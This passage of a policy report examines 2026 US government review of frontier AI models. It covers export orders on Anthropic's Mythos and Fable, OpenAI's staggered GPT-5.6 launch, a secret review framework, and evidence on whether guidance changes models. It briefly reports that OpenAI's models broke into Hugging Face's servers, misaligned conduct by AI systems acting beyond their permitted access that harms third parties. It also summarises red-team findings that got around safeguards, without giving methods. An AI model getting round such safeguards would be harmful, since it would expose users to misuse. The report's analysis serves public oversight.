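The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. Officials believed somebody had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, the administration said Amazon had raised the problem and Anthropic hadn't taken it seriously. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful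 Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), officials also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecoms company. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts took Anthropic's side in an open letter. Outsiders can't tell who was right without the government's evidence.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export bureau, later told a House committee that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that this was CAISI's job, according to S&P Global (2026). His answer suggests that CAISI's assessments can inform a binding order from the Commerce Secretary, so a developer that volunteers a model for testing may be providing evidence for restricting it.

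Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June he let more than 100 American institutions, and Anthropic's own foreign employees, use Mythos 5, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. He wrote that Anthropic had "committed to work with the U.S. government" on protocols, standards and releases for the two models, and he reserved the right to change the list of approved users at any time.

He withdrew the controls entirely on 30 June. By then Anthropic's undertaking covered future models, and the company had also agreed to look for security risks and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026). It had added a safeguard against the technique that worried officials. Techopedia reported that CAISI found the safeguard blocked more than 99 per cent of attempts.

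Anthropic's undertaking to consult officials about its next model is hard to classify as voluntary or compulsory. No statute requires it, but Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if the company broke its commitments. Anthropic's later cooperation is therefore the least voluntary of any developer's, because it has written notice of what the government may do if the cooperation stops.

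### The request to OpenAI

While Anthropic was negotiating, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6, a family of three models with Sol as the flagship. The National Cyber Director's office and the White House science and technology office asked the company to release the models first to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

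Lutnick and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model on 24 June. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval on a customer-by-customer basis*, citing The Information, reports that Lutnick warned OpenAI against going ahead without sign-off from more agencies. A company may hear a warning quite differently from a request for patience, especially when the caller has just shut down a competitor's best models.

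OpenAI began the limited preview on 26 June, the same day that Mythos 5 partly returned. About 20 organisations got access, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI told Roytburg and Nolan (2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*) that it shared customers' names and the government gave feedback.

Quartz (2026) was partly right that this went beyond the June executive order. The order did not make a general launch depend on the government's agreement, and the framework didn't exist yet. But the order did provide for officials to help choose trusted partners, so a list of approved customers was not a new idea.

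OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was acting at the government's request and didn't want such a process to become the "long-term default". It complained that the process kept its best tools from users, including people defending computer systems. It went along because it thought this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks".

CAISI then tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the company had a green light for a broad launch. A White House official disputed the phrase in the July *Scoop* from Axios (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". OpenAI itself said it had received a green light, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials*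 (2026), and launched the models on 9 July.

The official was right about the law. OpenAI could have offered GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June without breaking any rule, though Commerce might then have sent it a letter too. In practice, OpenAI acted as if it needed permission, waiting for an answer and launching two days after getting it.

| Date in 2026 | Government action | Legal force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
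| 12 June | Letter requiring a licence to export Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Binding order | Anthropic disabled both models for everyone |
| Reported 25 June | Request to limit GPT-5.6 | None | OpenAI started with about 20 organisations |
| 26 June | Letter easing the controls on Mythos 5 | Changed the binding order | More than 100 US institutions could use it |
| 30 June | Letter withdrawing the controls | Ended the order, with a right to restore it | Access began to return on 1 July |
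| August | Voluntary review framework | None | No public list of the models reviewed |

### The framework finished in August

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials presented the final version to companies the next day. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies among those present.

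Even the companies in the room didn't get a copy of the document, and officials wouldn't let them scan or photograph it. A September *Scoop* from Axios (2026) found that they were essentially relying on memory, which makes careful compliance difficult because their lawyers can't reread the document.

Public knowledge comes from people who attended or heard about the meetings. They told Axios for its August *Scoop* (2026) that a covered model is one with closed weights, state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. (Weights are the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Anyone can download and run a model with open weights.) Neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" has a clear definition, and one source summarised the government's position to Axios as "you know what I mean".

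Under a voluntary scheme, a developer has to recognise that its model might be covered before it can decide whether to volunteer. A cautious company will probably ask about all its models, but one that would rather not take part can truthfully say it didn't think its model qualified.

Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Officials learn more about what the public will get by testing a near-final version, but the developer then has less time to fix any problems they find. During the review, the models would sit in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If that is right, developers could lose a good deal more than a month of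 sales, because they use unreleased models in their own work. But the phrase could also refer to government employees.

Many practical questions were still open in September, including how a developer should approach the government and who would review the models. A White House official said work on "implementation" was continuing. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Officials refused a request for its text at the end of October.

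The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (9 October 2026) found no established criteria for becoming a trusted partner. It also objected that the director of the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models pass it, so no outsider would catch a mistake. It proposed that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers for money, check the assessments.

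Accounts differ on whether any companies agreed to the review. Nolan reported that the companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement, while Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the White House announced no agreements. Both could be true if the companies agreed informally. The accord that six companies signed on 29 September doesn't settle the question, since it concerns internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

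As of early December, there was no public record of which models, if any, had gone through the finished framework, or of whether any developer had refused. Most evidence on whether review was voluntary therefore comes from June and July, before the framework existed.

### What the companies lost

Anthropic lost the most. The controls lasted 18 days, and the company said hundreds of millions of people had access to the model it had to recall. Foreign customers fared worst during the partial release, because the approved list contained only American institutions. European officials and other allies told Semafor they were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington.

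Some of the burden fell on companies that never received a letter. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to check users' nationality. A business with foreign staff now had a reason to keep a second supplier, since it could lose access to a model within an afternoon.

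The request hurt OpenAI much less than the order hurt Anthropic. OpenAI lost at most 13 days of general sales, and the launch came about when Altman had told employees he hoped it would, a "couple of weeks" after the preview began. OpenAI also kept its roughly 20 early customers and did not have to withdraw a model that people had already built into their work.

Delay can also become routine. After the June executive order, lawyers at Skadden suggested in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) that developers assess whether their release schedules should allow for a government access period of up to 30 days. A developer that took the advice would have adjusted its plans to a framework that did not yet exist. Once the time is in the schedule, submitting a model adds little further burden, so the company has less reason to resist.

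Developers that officials didn't brief face "a complicated choice about whether to opt in", according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, because they would be agreeing to terms they hadn't seen. Many have less advanced models that the framework probably wouldn't cover, so they may never have to choose. But their customers may still prefer a product that has been through federal review.

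The framework excludes open models, whose weights are published. This spares their developers a delay and could help them catch up with the leaders. Some people argue that it could also hurt them, because buyers may come to favour "government-approved" closed models. Nolan found that companies working with open weights weren't sure whether they could submit their models anyway. The exclusion also covers the open Chinese models that US officials worry about most.

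### Why OpenAI agreed

OpenAI's decision has two main explanations. The company may have feared an export order like the one Anthropic had just received. Or officials may have had the same security concern about both companies' models, and OpenAI may have cooperated for reasons of its own.

The timing is one reason to think OpenAI accepted out of fear. The press reported the request 13 days after the letter, while Fable 5 was still offline, and the official who had signed the letter personally called Altman. OpenAI said publicly that it disliked the arrangement. It accepted because it saw this as the best path to a broad release, which suggests that it expected other paths to go worse.

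Kessler later came close to stating the threat outright. In July, Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked him whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the pathway in the June order. This is very hard to reconcile with the White House's statement, about a week earlier, that release decisions rest entirely with the companies. But Kessler spoke after GPT-5.6 had launched, so his reply can't explain why OpenAI agreed in June and matters much more for developers' later decisions.

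There is also good evidence that developers cooperate without the threat of an order. OpenAI was already working with the administration on GPT-5.6 before the letter to Anthropic, according to Axios' source. The testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI date from May. Anthropic itself kept Mythos from wide release in the spring because of the model's hacking abilities. In July, Google gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model, with no known threat against the company.

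OpenAI also gave a safety reason for Sol's phased release, saying that tests can't capture every way people might use a model. Sol had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, along with some of the building blocks of an attack, but hadn't produced a complete working attack on its own. It therefore fell short of the "Critical" level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities.

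In September, OpenAI again acted on its own policy with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the Critical level. It slowed the release for more safety testing and planned to limit the strongest hacking capabilities to a small group of trusted testers, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The delay shows that OpenAI will sometimes hold back a model when its own assessment calls for it. But by then the company knew what Commerce could do, so Astra is weaker evidence than anything from before June.

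A shared security concern is a better explanation for officials asking OpenAI to wait than for OpenAI agreeing. Axios' source said officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and there is little reason to doubt that. But even if the officials' concern was sincere, OpenAI may have agreed because it was afraid of them.

OpenAI had cooperated before, so it would likely have let CAISI test the model anyway. That cooperation is much weaker evidence that OpenAI would have let officials vet its customers or waited for more agencies to sign off. The company didn't say that its own policy required either step, and it told the government and the public that it didn't want the arrangement to continue. OpenAI probably chose to phase the launch in some way, but it probably didn't choose to give the government control over the customer list.

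Anthropic's experience doesn't fully support the idea that companies cooperate to avoid punishment. A threat works best when refusing makes punishment more likely, but Anthropic had worked with the government and access to its models was cut off anyway. A rival could have concluded that joining a review offers no protection. The letters of 26 and 30 June gave companies a clearer incentive to cooperate. Lutnick cited Anthropic's promises to cooperate when he restored access, and Kessler then linked export controls to leaving the voluntary path. By late July a developer had good reason to think that refusal would count against it.

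Whether federal model review was voluntary in 2026 depends on what the developer was agreeing to. Testing by CAISI was largely voluntary, since companies had accepted it before anyone used export controls against a model. The limits on GPT-5.6 were legally voluntary, but OpenAI probably accepted them under pressure. No developer has to join the August framework, but after Kessler's testimony it is difficult to say that refusing has no consequences.

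### Evidence that would settle it

The most useful document would be OpenAI's launch plan for GPT-5.6 as it stood on 11 June, the day before the letter to Anthropic. If the company already planned to release the model to a small group first and share their names with officials, the letter changed little. If it planned a general launch, fear becomes a better explanation, although a worrying test result in the next two weeks might also have changed the company's mind. The dates of the test results would help distinguish between these explanations.

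A record of Lutnick's call with Altman would show whether Lutnick mentioned export controls. If he did, few people would still call the request voluntary in practice. If he didn't, that would be weaker evidence that the request was voluntary, because Altman already knew about the letter.

Company filings may also help show whether review was voluntary. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had confidentially filed for US stock offerings by the end of June, according to Thomas and colleagues, and companies that sell shares to the public have to describe serious risks to their business. A developer could disclose in a filing that it might lose a model by declining a review, which it might not say at a White House event. The pending offerings also gave both companies a reason to avoid a public fight, whatever they thought about the security risk.

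Developers' later behaviour could be the clearest evidence of whether review was voluntary. Suppose a court ruled that Commerce can't use export controls on access to AI models. If developers kept submitting models for review and accepting limits on their first customers, fear of those controls can't have been their main reason for taking part. If they kept the testing but refused to let officials see their customer lists, that would suggest they had valued the tests all along and only tolerated the other conditions.

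## Has guidance changed how models behave and are tested?

The disputes of June and July 2026 were about when developers could release their models and who could use them first. Guidance could also lead a developer to add a safeguard, run a test it would have skipped, or train a model to refuse more requests. These changes are harder to trace to a government document than a delayed launch is, because developers have several other reasons to make them.

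Suppose NIST recommends testing whether models help novices with pathogens, and a developer starts doing so a few months later. An outsider who sees only that the test appeared can't tell whether the recommendation prompted it. The developer's business customers may have asked for the results, or it may have feared a scandal. Its own safety policy may have called for the test once its models reached a certain ability. NIST may even have learned about the test from that developer.

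A researcher could better estimate the effect of a set of recommendations by comparing companies that accepted them with similar companies that didn't, before and after. Suppose, with invented figures, that the first group's score for good practice rose from 30 to 53 per cent while the other group's rose from 25 to 40. The first group gained 8 points more, which might be due to the recommendations, but companies that accept recommendations might have improved more anyway. The main study of American AI commitments scored only companies that had made the commitments, and only afterwards.

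### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight promises, which the Biden administration published in The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to:

- attack their own models to find faults, which is called red-teaming, and have outsiders do the same
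- share information about risks with one another and with governments
- protect unreleased model weights from theft
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
- publish reports on what their models can and can't do
- do research on risks to society
- use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change

They intended to keep these promises until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

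Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the wording of the eight commitments. One indicator is whether the company limits access to model weights to staff who need it. Two of the researchers separately made all 480 judgments and agreed on 363, about 76 per cent. The whole team settled the rest. They gave credit only for what a company had published about itself by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports.

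The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13 per cent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, which matters because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The average score for this commitment is 17 per cent in the paper's abstract but 22.9 per cent in its results. Scoring Palantir, a data analysis company, at 0 per cent in one calculation and 100 per cent in the other would produce exactly this gap, and the paper lists both scores in different places. Protecting weights ranks last with either figure, and the overall average changes by less than one point.

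A company can score low without breaking a promise. It may guard its model weights well but say little about how, since the details would help a thief. The July 2023 text also limited its model-specific promises to models more powerful than any then available, so a company that never built one could score zero on some indicators and still have kept its word.

Two commitments largely avoid the secrecy problem, so their scores are better evidence of incomplete compliance than the overall average. The first was to publish reports on their models, so a company that published no report failed to meet it. The average score for this commitment was 64 per cent. The second was to reward people who report flaws, which works only if outsiders know about the reward. The average score for this commitment was 34 per cent, and half the companies scored zero.

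Some scores are too high. Companies averaged 92 per cent on marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of them got the points despite making no models that produce either. The eight companies that made such models averaged 84 per cent. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for helpful steps even where a company's other actions undermined them.

The study can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and none for companies that didn't sign. The scores suggest that existing habits mattered a good deal. The seven original signatories averaged 69 per cent and the eight that joined in September averaged 45 per cent, although both groups had more than 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business better. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps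 to advertise the models, but none got credit for helping citizens understand the technology, which earns a company very little.

The study recommends that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did and whether they would have done it anyway. Companies would have reason to make themselves look good, but a dated account of a specific change would be much easier to check than a general promise. A few accounts of this kind are the best evidence that government involvement changes safeguards.

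### Flaws found by government testers

By the end of 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic had earned credit for sharing non-public information with the government. Both had signed agreements in August 2024 that gave NIST's AI Safety Institute access to their models. Google and Microsoft had also promised in 2023 to work towards sharing information about risks, but their testing agreements came almost three years later, in May 2026. Given that delay, the promise was probably not the main reason for the agreements.

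In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described what government testers had found. OpenAI had given CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user. CAISI used the access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released version. It found two new security flaws that could, in some circumstances, have let a skilled attacker take over an agent's session and act as the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

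In the same period, the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded by making engineering fixes, changing how it enforced its policies, and further training the software that detects dangerous requests.

Testers from both governments examined the safeguards meant to stop Anthropic's Claude models from helping with dangerous biology. They found several ways around them, including one that worked across many kinds of request. Anthropic said this led it to restructure the safeguards to address the whole class of weakness, instead of only blocking the example it had received.

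In these accounts, a tester finds a flaw and reports it, and the company changes something specific in response. Concern about customers and reputation may explain why a company wanted to fix the flaw quickly, but not how it learned of it. The testers also had access that most outsiders lack, including versions of the models with some protections removed, so they could see which layer of a safeguard had failed.

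The companies or outside researchers might eventually have found the flaws themselves. In that case, government testing got them fixed sooner, which is still valuable because an attacker could have found them first. A more serious limitation is that the companies chose what to publish, and a developer has little reason to announce that it ignored a warning. These cases show that government testing can improve safeguards, but not how often it does.

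The examples from 2026 are more dramatic and harder to interpret. Anthropic added its new safeguard to Fable 5 while a binding order kept the model offline, so that change is evidence of what an export order can do. According to Fortune, Sam Altman said OpenAI made many changes during its talks with officials that summer. These could have been to safeguards, the launch plan or both.

Future cases may be harder to find, since CAISI has reportedly been ordered not to publish its assessments and the voluntary review framework is unpublished, as Conner noted in October. If that continues, the public will hear about flaws mainly from the companies whose models have them.

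The companies also gave up fairly little to make these fixes. Each repaired a product it wanted to sell, and none of the 2025 accounts describes a developer giving up a model because of what the government found. Advocates of statutes mostly doubt that companies will follow advice when it means giving up a launch, and this evidence doesn't resolve that doubt.

### Political neutrality in models the government buys

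American officials have also tried to influence what models say. In July 2025 the president signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which tells agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, truth-seeking, says a model should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge when the evidence is uncertain. The second, ideological neutrality, says developers shouldn't deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see that they are there.

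On 11 December 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-26-04, which explains how to apply the order. The office gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. At a minimum, an agency should get from a vendor an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model, instructions for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. An agency that needs to know more can ask how the developer trained the model and tested it for bias, and what hidden instructions it gives the model. The budget office told agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, and it did not set a minimum score for models.

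Most large developers could meet the minimum with documents they already had. Wang and colleagues found that 15 of the 16 companies they studied had published rules on inappropriate uses by the end of 2024, a year before the memorandum. The system for reporting biased answers may have been new for some vendors, but many chatbots already had a button for complaining about answers.

Developers published more about political bias after the order. In October 2025, OpenAI described a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics, and reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30 per cent less bias than earlier ones. In November, Anthropic released a test that gives a model paired requests from opposing political positions and checks whether it helps equally with both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 per cent for even-handedness, compared with 97 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 66 per cent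 for Meta's Llama 4.

The dates give only weak support for crediting the order with these changes. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 15 days after the president signed the order, so it must have done nearly all the training beforehand. Anthropic said it had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024. Meta announced in April 2025, three months before the order, that it was trying to correct a left-leaning bias in its models and that Llama 4 refused fewer questions on contested political subjects.

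The companies may have been anticipating the administration's wishes. Trump had been president since January 2025 and his allies had complained about "woke" chatbots for years, so developers could tell even without an executive order that a biased answer could cause trouble in Washington. But they also had a commercial reason to make the same change, because users on both sides of politics dislike being lectured. The order and memorandum probably affected what developers measure and disclose more than how their models answer. A clear difference between the versions sold to agencies and those sold to the public would be better evidence of an effect on answers.

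### China's thresholds for refusals

China's guidance on model outputs is much more precise. In February 2024, the standards committee TC260 published TC260-003, a technical document on basic security requirements for generative AI services. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, so it doesn't bind companies by itself.

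The 2024 document lists 31 kinds of risk, including discrimination, privacy violations, and content that undermines the socialist system. It recommends that a provider build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks, plus at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it shouldn't. The provider then draws samples and checks the answers against fixed thresholds.

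| Test | Smallest sample | Threshold | Failures allowed in that sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to the general risk questions | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable | 100 |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused | 15 |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused | 15 |

The test for excessive refusals prevents a provider from passing with a model that refuses everything sensitive. Its questions cover subjects such as Chinese history, culture and political institutions, which a cautious provider might otherwise have its model avoid. The model therefore has to distinguish acceptable questions about Chinese politics from forbidden ones, which is much harder than blocking a list of words.

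The thresholds also give developers that need to pass a reason to aim higher than the stated numbers, because the result depends partly on which questions are sampled. A model that would refuse 94 per cent of all forbidden questions falls short of the standard, but has a little over a one in four chance of passing on a random sample of 300. One that would refuse 97 per cent passes about 98 per cent of the time.

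The guidance also covers training data. Before using a data source, a provider should take a random sample and reject the source if more than 5 per cent of the sample is illegal or harmful.

Companies take these numbers seriously because they have to register. Under binding rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register before it offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The company applies through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and submits an assessment based on the standard. By the end of March 2025 the regulator had registered 346 services. Binding law supports the recommended standard, as it does the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models.

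Direct evidence that companies change their models to pass official review comes from an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou, who told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company had failed on its first attempt, for reasons that weren't very clear. It asked others in the industry for advice, made adjustments and passed the second time. The process took months. Officials tested the models' answers themselves, so a company couldn't rely on its own favourable report.

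Some of the resulting behaviour comes from the models themselves, not just from filters added to Chinese apps. After the Chinese developer DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model, the American search company Perplexity retrained it in February 2025 to answer questions on subjects the original avoided. Perplexity wouldn't have needed to retrain it if DeepSeek had relied only on a filter in its own app.

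The standard is not the only cause of this. Chinese law already forbids AI services from generating content that threatens state power or national unity, so companies would train their models to avoid such content even without a published threshold. The standard's own effect is easiest to detect in its limit on refusing acceptable questions, because fear of the law pushes companies to refuse more. If Chinese models answered more harmless political questions after February 2024 while still refusing forbidden ones, the standard would be a likely reason.

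China's example shows the risk of judging guidance by how much it changes a model. The Chinese government has more influence over Chinese models' answers than the US budget office has over American ones, but it uses much of that influence for political censorship. A precise target backed by registration could also be used for biological safety, but the results would depend on whether the target was sensible.

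### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The accord that technology executives signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 is officially the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The president signed it himself, as did Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and xAI's Elon Musk. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text, under which each company promises "four layers of controls and audits":

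1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and keep it from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team with the power to make sure these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
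4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the other layers and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. They accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and promised to carry out the steps whether or not a law required it.

President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", according to Duball, and nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump also told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models, which seems inconsistent with a promise to bring in external auditors. Zuckerberg called the agreement "a start".

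Much of the accord resembles the 2023 commitments, which every signatory except xAI had made. Wang and colleagues credited the other five with both internal and external red-teaming by the end of 2024. The accord lets a company use an "auditor or evaluator", so a developer might try to comply by using the outside testers it already employs. That would miss much of the point, because a red-teamer tries to make a model misbehave, whereas an auditor should also check whether the company noticed the misbehaviour, told the right people and acted on it.

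The internal team could be a bigger change. In the study of the 2023 commitments, only Google among these five companies got credit for empowering its trust and safety team, the nearest equivalent. OpenAI's experience shows why such a team needs real power. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its models broke into Hugging Face's servers. According to Duball's account, executives had also called for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. An internal team that could only write memos might well have been ignored too.

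The accord had no deadlines at first. On 3 December, officials from the White House's SI Force met the six signatories and agreed on deadlines, with SpaceX now representing xAI, which it owns. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them from a White House statement. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

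The dates make the promises easier to check, since a company either has an auditor on 1 January or it doesn't. But each auditor could start work a month before its client has any minimum standards to audit. The client will also write those standards itself, so an auditor could confirm full compliance with a weak standard. Stan points out that there is also no deadline for finishing the first audit.

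The choice of auditors is another weakness. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter requirements, but the concern is reasonable because a developer that picks and pays its auditor can avoid firms known for finding problems.

Agencies continued to publish advice alongside the accord, including ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with AI agents (gHale, *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, October 2026). One of these practices is to notify the government.

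### Ranking the evidence

The cases differ in how well the evidence connects something the government did to a specific change in a model or its testing. From strongest to weakest, they are:

| Case | Best evidence of change | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Government testing | Companies fixed particular flaws that testers had reported | Companies chose which cases to publish |
| China's standard | A company failed, adjusted its model and passed | Binding law and registration supply most of the pressure |
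| US neutrality guidance | Developers published tests of political bias | Much of the work came before the order |
| 2023 commitments | Companies met about half the indicators | No earlier scores and no comparison group |
| Joint Commitment | Companies agreed to deadlines | The deadlines had not arrived by early December 2026 |

China's standard has the largest effect, since it influences the training data and answers of hundreds of services. It ranks below government testing because its effect is so hard to separate from that of the law behind it. The testing cases involve a handful of flaws at two companies, but in those cases the government's contribution is clear.

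Evidence about the Joint Commitment's effect could improve quickly. Five of its six signatories have scores for 2024, which provide a rough baseline, and developers that made the 2023 commitments but did not sign this one, such as Microsoft and Amazon, provide a comparison. If the signatories' internal teams gained the power to stop a dangerous test during 2027 and those at Microsoft and Amazon didn't, the evidence that the Joint Commitment changed behavior would be stronger than it ever was for the 2023 commitments.

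## What guidance gains when laws and contracts refer to it

China's recommended standard for chatbots gets most of its force from binding registration rules. American and European lawmakers use milder versions of this method, in which a binding law or contract refers to a voluntary document. A company then gains something by following the document or loses something by ignoring it, though the gain or loss is often smaller than it first looks.

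### The Cybersecurity Framework

The best American example is NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. In 2013 President Obama ordered NIST to write it for companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks, and NIST published it in 2014. It sorted security work into five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Congress confirmed NIST's role later that year but kept the framework voluntary.

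Liu describes how the framework became compulsory for federal agencies without a new statute. Each agency already had a chief information officer in charge of security and an inspector general who audited that work every year. In 2016 officials rearranged the audit questions under the framework's five functions, so agencies were answering in its terms before anyone required them to use it. In 2017 President Trump ordered agencies to use the framework and to report within 90 days on how they were doing so. The White House budget office could flag or cut the technology budget of an agency that did badly.

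Liu thinks government contracts then helped to spread the framework among private companies. Another NIST document, SP 800-171, on protecting sensitive government information, has even more force because defence contracts require it. In 2024 Pennsylvania State University paid $1.25 million to settle allegations that it hadn't met cybersecurity requirements in its contracts with the Pentagon and NASA. NIST can't fine a university, but the Justice Department can sue one that takes federal money after promising to follow NIST's advice and then fails to follow it.

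Several states also reward companies for following the Cybersecurity Framework. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a company sued over a data breach has a defence if its security programme reasonably conforms to the framework or another listed standard. Liu mentions similar laws in Iowa, Connecticut and Utah, though Connecticut's protects companies only from punitive damages.

The framework is still voluntary for private infrastructure as a whole. NIST wrote it for infrastructure companies more than a decade ago, but a power company with no federal contracts can ignore it.

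### The privacy principles that never became law

The Obama administration's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights of 2012 had a similar start. It set out seven rights that people should have over their personal data, and the president said he would work with Congress to put them into law. In 2015 his administration drafted a bill that would have let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce them. Industry called the bill a barrier to innovation, privacy groups said it was full of loopholes and would override stronger state laws, and nobody in Congress introduced it.

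Liu's explanation is that the government had power over its own agencies and contractors but no comparable power over companies like Facebook. I think this is right but incomplete. A company that follows good security advice protects itself from hackers, whereas one that gives users more control over their data may lose advertising revenue. The two cases differ in both government power and company self-interest, so we can't tell from them which mattered more.

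Frontier AI has something in common with each of them. The government buys a lot of AI and already uses contracts to promote its guidance on political neutrality. Liu expects this buying power to influence the wider market. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, makes a similar point about California's certification scheme for companies that sell AI to the state. But following advice to delay or withhold a dangerous model costs a developer money, as following the privacy principles would have done. An agency that wants a model to summarise documents also has little reason to insist on biology tests, and a developer can always give up the contract.

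### Texas and Colorado

Some state AI laws reward companies for following NIST's advice on AI. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids companies from developing or deploying AI with certain harmful aims, such as encouraging suicide or crime. Only the state attorney general can sue, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem. The penalty for a violation that can't be fixed is between $80,000 and $200,000.

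A company isn't liable for a violation it discovers through an internal review if it "substantially complies with the most recent version" of NIST's generative AI profile (the 2024 companion to the AI Risk Management Framework) or with another recognised framework.

This defence is narrow, because it covers only violations that the company discovers itself, and a company that discovers one through red-teaming or outside feedback is protected without following any framework. Most of the law's prohibitions also depend on intent, and a company would usually know about an intentional violation without an internal review. I doubt that many companies will adopt NIST's profile because of this clause.

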